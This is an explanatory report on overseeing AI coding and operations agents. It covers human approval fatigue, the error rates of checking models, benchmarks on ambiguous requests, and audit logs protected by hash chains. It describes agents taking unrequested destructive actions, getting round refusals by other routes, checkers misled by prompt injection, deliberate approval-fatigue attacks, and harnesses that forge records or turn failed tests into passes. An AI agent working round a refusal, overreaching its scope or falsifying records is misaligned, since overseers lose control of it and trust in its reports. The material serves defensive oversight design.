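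Vague instructions create the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the checking model in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule could forbid every deletion on the shared server, but then the agent couldn't help users who wanted branches deleted there.

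Cases like these need the judgement of a person or a checking model.

### Sorting actions before anyone reviews them

A company can decide whether to send an action to a human or a checking model by considering how clearly someone has authorised it, how hard it is to undo, and how many people and systems it affects. Software practitioners already judge permission requests similarly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6 percent said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

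Authorisation should come before impact, because a small, reversible action can still be one that nobody wanted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the checking model in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sometimes let low impact make up for weak authorisation. The model rates each action's authorisation and risk. In one test, it rated 30 forbidden actions as weakly authorised and medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons for 15 of those approvals included the action being reversible, limited or small.

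For the shop's agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Authorisation | Undo and reach | Where the action goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule covers this exact target | Easy to undo, affects one service | A fixed rule allows it | Restarting `checkout-api` during an incident |
| The task covers this kind of action but doesn't name the target | Easy to undo, affects few people | A checking model | Blocking five addresses for 30 minutes |
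| The task covers this kind of action | Hard to undo, or affects many people | A person | Blocking a whole address range permanently |
| Unclear whether the task covers it at all | Any | Back to whoever set the task, to state what the agent may do | Deleting old files to free disk space |
| A rule forbids it | Any | A fixed rule denies it | Changing the audit log |

This splits the firewall proposal into two decisions. At night, a checking model can approve the agent's request for a short block on a few addresses, and in the morning an engineer can decide whether to extend it.

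Reasonable people will place borderline actions in different rows. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer and label 125 agent actions. Agreement between the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the results are only a rough guide to how much people would disagree, but they are still a good reason for the shop to agree on a list of worked examples before an incident.

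### How well people review single actions

The traditional safeguard is to ask the user before every risky step. This is known to cause approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests start approving them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval.

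Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

The same August article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6 percent) and Anthropic's checking model blocked 937 (89 percent).

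Testers blocked the command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can therefore explain only part of the failure, since testers usually failed to block it even early in a session.

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the checking model let through, so a person may catch few of a checking model's mistakes.

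The 13.6 percent rate may not apply to engineers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own data at risk and knew little about what belonged there. An engineer who would have to repair the damage might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts faster. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checking model blocked in this experiment.

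Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A language model judged that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the checking model. The difference may partly reflect how users chose their mode, since people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

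People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. The session was short and unwanted actions were frequent, so participants had reason to stay alert. Many of the unwanted actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factors made people more careful, but together they suggest that how well people review depends heavily on what they are shown and how often.

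In a second group, a model allowed 8 of the actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9 percent, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement.

A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were later asked about unwanted actions, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, this group blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, the worst result of the three. Setting a rule to "ask" only postpones the decision, though an administrator may feel that it has restricted the agent.

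In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than reported, since few people like to describe themselves as careless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, showing a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not its effect on the files.

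### How a checking model decides

Anthropic's checking model takes the place of the person who would otherwise click "approve". The company calls this arrangement auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in terminal sessions unless someone has changed the setting, so a company may already depend on it without having decided to. An action goes through the following steps:

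1. **Fixed rules run first.** Rules that deny an action or require a person's approval apply before the checking model sees anything, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. An allowlist then lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with any narrow exceptions the user has added. Auto mode suspends very broad exceptions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

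2. **Edits to files inside the project pass unchecked.** Anthropic's reasoning is that users can review and reverse these through version control.

3. **The harness prepares a reduced transcript.** It keeps the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. An agent might write that an action is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a checking model that read this might believe it. Tool results can contain prompt injections, so a separate filter scans those before the agent reads them.

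4. **A fast first stage answers yes or no.** It produces a single word, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Most actions pass here.

5. **A second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.** It gets the same transcript but works through the question before deciding. It has to judge whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal.

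6. **A denial goes back to the agent with the reason.** The agent also receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false block therefore usually costs one retry and not the whole task.

7. **Repeated denials stop the agent.** After three in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the process.

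The last step matters for the shop's remediation agent, which works at night. Nobody is watching its session, so three denials in a row would end its work on the incident. The shop should make sure that this pages an engineer.

OpenAI built a similar checker, called Auto-review, for Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which most actions need no approval, and the checking model judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The checking model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

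The two companies disagree about what the checking model should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's checker sees tool outputs and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up for itself. Anthropic tried including both tool outputs and agent messages and found that its checker then did worse on overeager actions. But without tool results, Anthropic's checker can't tell, for example, whose job the agent is asking to cancel if the request names job 4471 and the user never mentioned that number.

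### Error rates and what they mean over 10,000 actions

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for each stage. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions, meaning dangerous steps an agent took while honestly trying to finish a task.

| | False-positive rate | Miss rate on overeager actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
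| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17 percent is very uncertain because it represents about 9 misses in only 52 actions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later, so it contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked.

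To apply these rates, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless.

| Result | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | about 849 | about 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | about 9 | about 8 |
| Dangerous actions let through | about 1 | about 2 |

Even with both stages, about five of every six blocks are mistakes, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one and even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the shop sent every block to an engineer to review, the engineer would see mostly false alarms and would soon learn to override them. Both vendors return the denial to the agent first, which leaves far fewer cases for a person.

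The number of misses is also less certain than it appears in the table. The confidence interval ranges from one to three of the ten dangerous actions getting through. Whether that is tolerable depends on the actions, since one unwanted restart in 10,000 actions would hardly bother the shop, while one deleted customer database might put it out of business.

Anthropic examined cases where its checking model had let dangerous actions through. In most of them, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of each attempt outweighed its benefits.

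### Tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found far higher miss rates on tasks designed so that the user's goal is clear but the permitted targets are not. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 such operations tasks. Claude Code's auto mode missed 81 percent of the out-of-scope actions.

Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting old files was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the underlying records directly. But even among the actions it did judge, the checking model missed 70.3 percent of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because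 the workload is so different.

Yang and colleagues ran newer versions of three coding agents on the same benchmark in the autumn. Its tasks include restarting services and cancelling jobs, so they are closer to the shop's work than those in most tests of coding agents.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
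| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

A stronger checking model didn't solve the problem. For Codex and Qwen Code, misses stayed about the same or rose. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product blocks an action when it gets no answer. False blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

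Most of the errors had a simpler cause, which was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, the user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own. A careful person with the same information could not have known this either.

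Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, the owner and usually the component. On the same 132 actions, miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and false blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a company's own instructions won't always be. All the evidence on misses also comes from one benchmark. Even so, a company can write clearer task descriptions today, and doing so seems to help more than buying a better checker.

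The experiment may also explain the disagreement over tool outputs. In a common test across several models, the miss rate on vague requests was about the same with tool outputs (62 percent) as without them (58 percent). When the scope was stated, tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9 percent to 2. A checker that is told who owns a job can use that fact only if it also has a rule about owners. The shop could supply such facts from its own inventory, which would be harder for an attacker to tamper with than a web log. Once the shop has both the rule and the fact, it can often write a fixed rule that handles the case without the checking model.

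Taken together, the published miss rates depend far more on the kind of action than on the vendor:

| Actions tested | Source | Miss rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the checker | Anthropic, with Apollo Research | 7% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI | about 10% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
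| Actions under ambiguous requests | Yang and colleagues | 54–93% |

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through prompt injection, and none succeeded. This shows little about the checking model, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without it. There is better evidence for OpenAI's checker, Auto-review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and about 6 percent with Auto-review. The checker therefore appears to have stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

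### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends human review, even though its experiment might seem to support removing people altogether. In March it wrote that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

The main reason to have a human review irreversible actions is the damage a single miss can do. A checking model that misses 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands is good enough for actions the IT team can reverse in a minute, but much too weak to be the last safeguard before a deletion. An engineer can also find out things that aren't in the transcript, for instance by asking the network team whether anyone still uses an address range. A checking model's mistakes can also repeat across agents. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review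 into approving commands, and an attacker who finds one can try it on every agent that uses the same checker.

Some of Anthropic's customers already keep risky actions for human approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts show that the approach can work, but Anthropic chose the customers for publicity, so they may not be typical.

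Human review helps only if the person actually reviews the action. The testers who blocked 13.6 percent were human reviewers too. Amazon made peer review mandatory after the Kiro incident, but a second engineer who approves without checking would add very little. The company therefore has to arrange the work so that reviewers have a reason and enough time to read what they approve.

**Reviewers may catch more dangerous actions if they get fewer requests.** Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20 percent. When all 125 actions went to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64 percent went, 42 percent got through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. This result depends on the assumed decline, which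 nobody has yet measured in people who review agents. Yan's second group suggests that a modest cut in requests may help less than expected, but a team that sends its engineers three requests a week is in a different position from one that sends them 50 a night. OpenAI advises fixing the boundary first, for example by permitting one exact test command, so that routine actions need no review.

Limiting requests also blocks an attack that relies on tiring the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the tired reviewer 40 percent of the time under a policy that sent most routine actions for review, but never under one that sent about a quarter of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce approval fatigue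 deliberately. If the shop's agent suddenly asks for ten approvals in an hour, the harness should pause it.

**Reviewing plans and enforcing them.** People reject far more plans than commands, which shows that they read the plans, whatever their reasons for rejecting them. A plan also shows how the steps fit together. An engineer who sees "restart the service, block the range, close the ticket" may notice that no step checks whether customers can pay again. Approving a plan shouldn't authorize everything the agent does afterwards, so the policy layer should compare each later call with the approved targets and arguments, and require new approval if they differ. It also helps if the reviewer can change a proposal. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand an action back to a person who corrects its parameters before it runs.

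**Show the effect and the way back.** Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether someone can undo the action, and how. For the shop's firewall change, with invented figures, the request might contain the following:

| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Change | Block 203.0.113.0/24 at the outer firewall, with no end date |
| Reason for review | Affects 256 addresses; the ticket names none of them |
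| People affected | 31 customers ordered from this range in the past month (from the order database) |
| Undo | Remove the rule in the firewall console; orders lost meanwhile can't be recovered |
| Evidence | The original log lines, with the agent's summary below them |
| Smaller alternative | Block the five busiest addresses for 30 minutes |

The number of customers comes from the shop's own database, not from the agent, and is probably the line that would make an engineer stop.

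A second reviewer should be free to reject the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work and that they not benefit from its approval. An engineer waiting to close the incident would benefit, so a colleague from the network team would be a better choice, though this adds some waiting time. The two reviewers should also decide separately, since one who sees that the other has already approved may stop reading. A checking model can filter out the obvious cases first, but reviewers shouldn't see its approval, for the same reason.

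If one request in a hundred is dangerous and the shop sends three a week, an engineer will see a dangerous one about every eight months, which is too rarely to judge the quality of review. The same paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The shop could occasionally send a fake request, such as a rule that opens the internal network, with the firewall set to ignore it. Engineers should know that such tests happen. If they miss several, the shop should look at the number of requests and the wording of the prompts before it looks at the engineers. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks.

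**A refusal should cover what the reviewer meant.** A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. OpenAI now tells Codex, after its checking model denies a request, not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. A person's refusal should carry the same instruction, and the approval prompt should let the reviewer choose between "not this command" and "not this result". If they choose the second, the IT team can turn the refusal into a `forbid` rule that lasts until the ticket closes.

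## Keeping a record that can be audited, and watching it

Suppose an engineer refuses the remediation agent's request to block a whole address range, and in the morning the firewall blocks that range anyway. The agent may have found another way, or a colleague may have added the rule by hand. To find out which, the IT team needs a record of the request, the refusal and every later change to the firewall. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, because its answer, like the one the PocketOS agent gave after deleting the database, is newly generated text rather than a record of what happened.

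### The fields of an audit record

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, proposed a minimum set of fields. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, which is still a work in progress. The July version (IETF, 2026) has seven mandatory fields, which the table compares with what the shop needs.

| Field | Question it helps answer | In the draft's minimum? |
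|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted? | Yes |
| User or system it acted for | Who set the task? | Yes, if there is one |
| Delegated authority | Which permission did the agent use, and who issued it? | No |
| Model and policy version | What was in force that night? | No |
| Tool or resource | What did the agent use? | Yes |
| Arguments | What exactly did it ask for? | No |
| Decision | Did the policy layer allow it? | Yes |
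| Result | What changed? | No |
| Time | When did it happen? | Yes |
| Links to earlier steps | What led to it? | Only a shared identifier |

The draft's other two entries are any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause.

The missing arguments are probably the largest gap. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log can meet this minimum without naming the recipient of an email. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it records. The shop's rule permits restarts of only two services, so a log without service names can't show that the agent followed it.

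A complete record of the restart might look like this:

```json
{
  "record": "a-1042",
  "time": "2026-11-18T02:14:07Z",
  "task": "INC-4821",
  "trace": "7f3a91",
  "earlier_steps": ["a-1039", "a-1041"],
  "agent": "remediation-agent",
  "acting_for": {
    "system": "checkout-monitor",
    "responsible": "engineer-17"
  },
  "authority": {
    "grant": "g-771",
    "issuer": "authorisation-server",
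    "scope": "restart checkout-api in production",
    "expires": "2026-11-18T02:19:00Z"
  },
  "versions": {
    "model": "ops-model-2026-10",
    "harness": "4.2",
    "policy": "restart-rules-14"
  },
  "tool": "restart_service",
  "arguments": {
    "service": "checkout-api",
    "environment": "production"
  },
  "decision": {
    "outcome": "allow",
    "rule": "restart-during-incident",
    "facts": {"ticket_status": "open", "restarts_past_hour": 0}
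  },
  "model_input": {"store": "restricted", "hash": "c41e..."},
  "stated_reason": "Memory use has risen for four hours.",
  "result": {
    "status": "success",
    "reported_by": "checkout-api",
    "memory_before": "97%",
    "memory_after": "31%"
  }
}
```

No person asked for this restart, so `acting_for` names the monitoring system that raised the alert and the engineer responsible for the agent that night. The `facts` are the values the policy engine used, which an auditor needs to rerun the decision. The text the model received is kept in a separate store that fewer people can read, and its hash lets an auditor confirm that nobody has changed it since.

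The example combines two entries that the policy layer should write separately, because if it logs only after a call returns, a restart that hangs halfway leaves no entry. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a logging pattern that writes one entry before a call, another after it, and a different one if the call fails.

The log also needs entries for refusals, retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues give an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule or found a way around it. In the shop's case, the record of the five-address block is much more informative when the log also shows the refused request for the whole range.

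### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers who want to know why a task was slow or expensive usually start with a trace. A trace is a tree of spans, each of which is a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports such data, has conventions for naming the spans of generative AI systems. With invented times, the restart task could produce this tree:

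```
invoke_agent remediation-agent     60 s
├─ chat                             4 s
├─ execute_tool search_logs         1 s
├─ chat                             9 s
├─ execute_tool restart_service    38 s
└─ chat                             6 s
```

Each `chat` span records a call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span records a tool call. The spans also include details such as the model's name, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the reason the model stopped.

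OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the telemetry leaves out prompt text and tool arguments by default because they may be sensitive. A company that turns on tracing with the default settings will therefore learn that the agent restarted something, but not what it restarted. If the company also turns on content capture, the trace needs the same protection as any customer data it records.

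The same article lists what several coding agents export. Copilot in the VS Code editor exports traces, measurements and events. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and measurements, and Claude Code does the same, with traces in beta.

The conventions are already in use but unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released anything from it by August 21. In November, OpenTelemetry (2026) was still presenting new tooling for adding the conventions to agent frameworks.

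Field names may therefore change. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing software should keep sending the older names by default and offer the newest ones as an option, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same thing. The company should pin the version it accepts and translate the fields into its own names before they reach the audit log.

A trace also can't replace the audit log, because many companies keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks. The `trace` field in the record above links the two while the trace exists.

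### Hash chains and signatures

A log is weak evidence against an administrator who can edit it undetected. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short value that changes completely if even one character changes. In a chain, each record's hash covers both its content and the previous record's hash.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, build a simple version with the hash function SHA-256, in which the first record uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Three of the shop's records might form this chain, with invented and shortened hashes:

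| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:09, search the `checkout-api` log, allowed | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, restart `checkout-api`, allowed | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 02:20, block 203.0.113.0/24, denied | b04a | e95d |

If someone changes the service in record 2 to `cart-api`, a program that checks the chain recomputes the record's hash, gets 31f8 instead of b04a, and reports a mismatch. If they also replace b04a with 31f8, record 3 no longer matches, because it still contains b04a as its previous hash.

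But a forger who can write to the whole log can also recompute record 3's hash. The chain then verifies but ends in a different hash, say 5a77. Only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, e95d, will notice. Deleting record 3 also leaves a valid chain, and the deletion can be detected with the same copy.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service that runs on a separate machine from the agent, therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it outside the system, where it can't be changed. The shop could send the hash to its accountants every hour.

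Signatures add proof of who wrote a record. The writer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without trusting the system that stored the record. But a forger who has the private key can sign the forged chain as well.

### Why a sealed log can still be wrong

A valid hash chain shows that the records haven't changed since they were written, but not that they are true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

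Harnesses also leave gaps in the record without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, this and a similar fault left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs. The missing calls never ran, so the gaps hid no changes to any system, but the attempts still matter to an investigator who suspects a workaround.

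Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem of altered records. In one study, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three models and a group of people whether each record had been altered.

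| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't spot them even when comparing them with the original, so cruder forgeries would be easier to notice. But someone covering up a mistake would probably take some care too.

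A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran the harnesses in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of all traffic with the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were fabrications or changes.

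Under rules fixed before the GPT-5.5 runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 clean records. On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of that set's 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, but only one after they added more exceptions. A company should therefore expect to spend some time adjusting such a comparison to its own harness.

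The ledger needs to cover effects as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the ledger of model traffic, so that ledger recorded the false pass. The ledger of processes showed that the test program had ended with an error, which exposed all 11 cases.

All of these runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. If their honesty is in doubt, a copy of the record held by someone else can help. The model vendor's stored copies of 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte.

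The shop already has most of what it needs for such a comparison. The gateway can record each tool call, the checkout service logs its own restarts, and the firewall keeps a history of its rules. These logs should have different administrators from the harness. If the service logs a restart that has no matching audit record, somebody or something restarted it by another route. The tool wrongly reported success if there is an audit record for a restart that the service didn't log.

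The chain and the second record can confirm that the model wrote a reason, such as "Memory use has risen for four hours", but not that it was the real one.

### The five dimensions of Auditable Agents

Protection from tampering is only one of five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for an auditable agent:

- **Action recoverability:** the log contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them.
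- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also contains the context, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the log whether each action followed the rules.
- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can follow an action back through the tools and agents involved to the person who started the task.
- **Evidence integrity:** the log is protected against changes. The levels run from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures.

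The list is useful for checking a log's design, because a log can do well on one condition and fail another. The integrity scale's weakness is that a signed log reaches the highest level even if the harness left out half of what happened. Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, corrects this in the later paper by treating completeness as a separate test.

Nian and colleagues argue that current systems fall short, citing a scan of six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, searches source code for risky patterns without running it. It reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

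These are security findings, and nobody measured how well the six projects could be audited. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a system with such faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The inference is weaker than they suggest, because a tool that runs a dangerous command without checking it can still log the command accurately. Several of the projects are also research software that few companies would run in production. Dai and colleagues' survey of 16 frameworks is more direct evidence of the gap. To show that better records are practical, Nian and colleagues point to Aegis, a policy layer that signs and chains a record of each tool call it intercepts.

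When several agents write parts of one report and someone copies the text into an email without the logs, the information about which agent wrote what is lost. A method called implicit execution tracing addresses this by using a secret key to embed a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor who has the keys can later look for the signals in the text and estimate where one agent's work ends and the next begins.

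In tests with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens to the right agent. The segments it found overlapped with the real ones by 81 to 84 percent, and the order it gave for the contributions scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity to the true order. In separate tests, the researchers removed all agent names, shuffled the boundaries between turns, and replaced sensitive passages with placeholders. Without names, attribution to agents scored only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. If this figure is the share of correct answers, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, but the other methods' low scores suggest a stricter measure.

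The method would do little for the shop. It has to be in place before the text is written, and it requires control over how the model chooses its words, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. More importantly, it identifies the author of a text, and a restart leaves no text to search for a signal. Nian and colleagues also say that the method can't check compliance or repair a log that somebody has altered.

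### Redaction, access and retention

Removing a record breaks a hash chain, which seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* avoids this conflict by encrypting the sensitive content and storing it apart from the fields that the chain protects. Each record's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent made a request and what the policy layer decided.

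Short content can be recovered from a plain hash. An IPv4 address, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. For such fields, the company should use a hash that depends on a secret key, and delete the key along with the content. To remove the data completely, it also has to delete the copies in backups and traces.

No investigator needs the values of passwords or tokens, so the harness should replace each one with the identifier of its credential before writing to the record.

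The IETF draft leaves the retention period to each company, but EU law will require at least six months for high-risk systems. The shop might keep the model's input text for 60 days and the audit records for two years, and suspend deletion for any incident in dispute. Second records can hold much less. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed to decide whether the agent complied. For restarts, the service, the time and the caller's identity may be enough.

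The agent already has no permission to change the audit log, and it shouldn't be able to read it either. Engineers can use the audit records freely, but they should have to give a reason for opening the stored model input, and each access should be logged. Otherwise anyone in IT can search the customer data in that input without leaving a trace.

### Monitoring after the fact

Most companies will first want alerts for a few patterns that are almost always worth a look. The IETF draft recommends combining events from agents, tools and services to detect replayed requests, confused deputies, gains in privilege and unexpected sequences of actions. For the shop, useful alerts might include these:

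| Pattern | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A restart in the service's log with no audit record | A channel that nobody is checking | Revoke the agent's credentials |
| A permitted call with no result after five minutes | A crash, or a lost record | Check the service itself |
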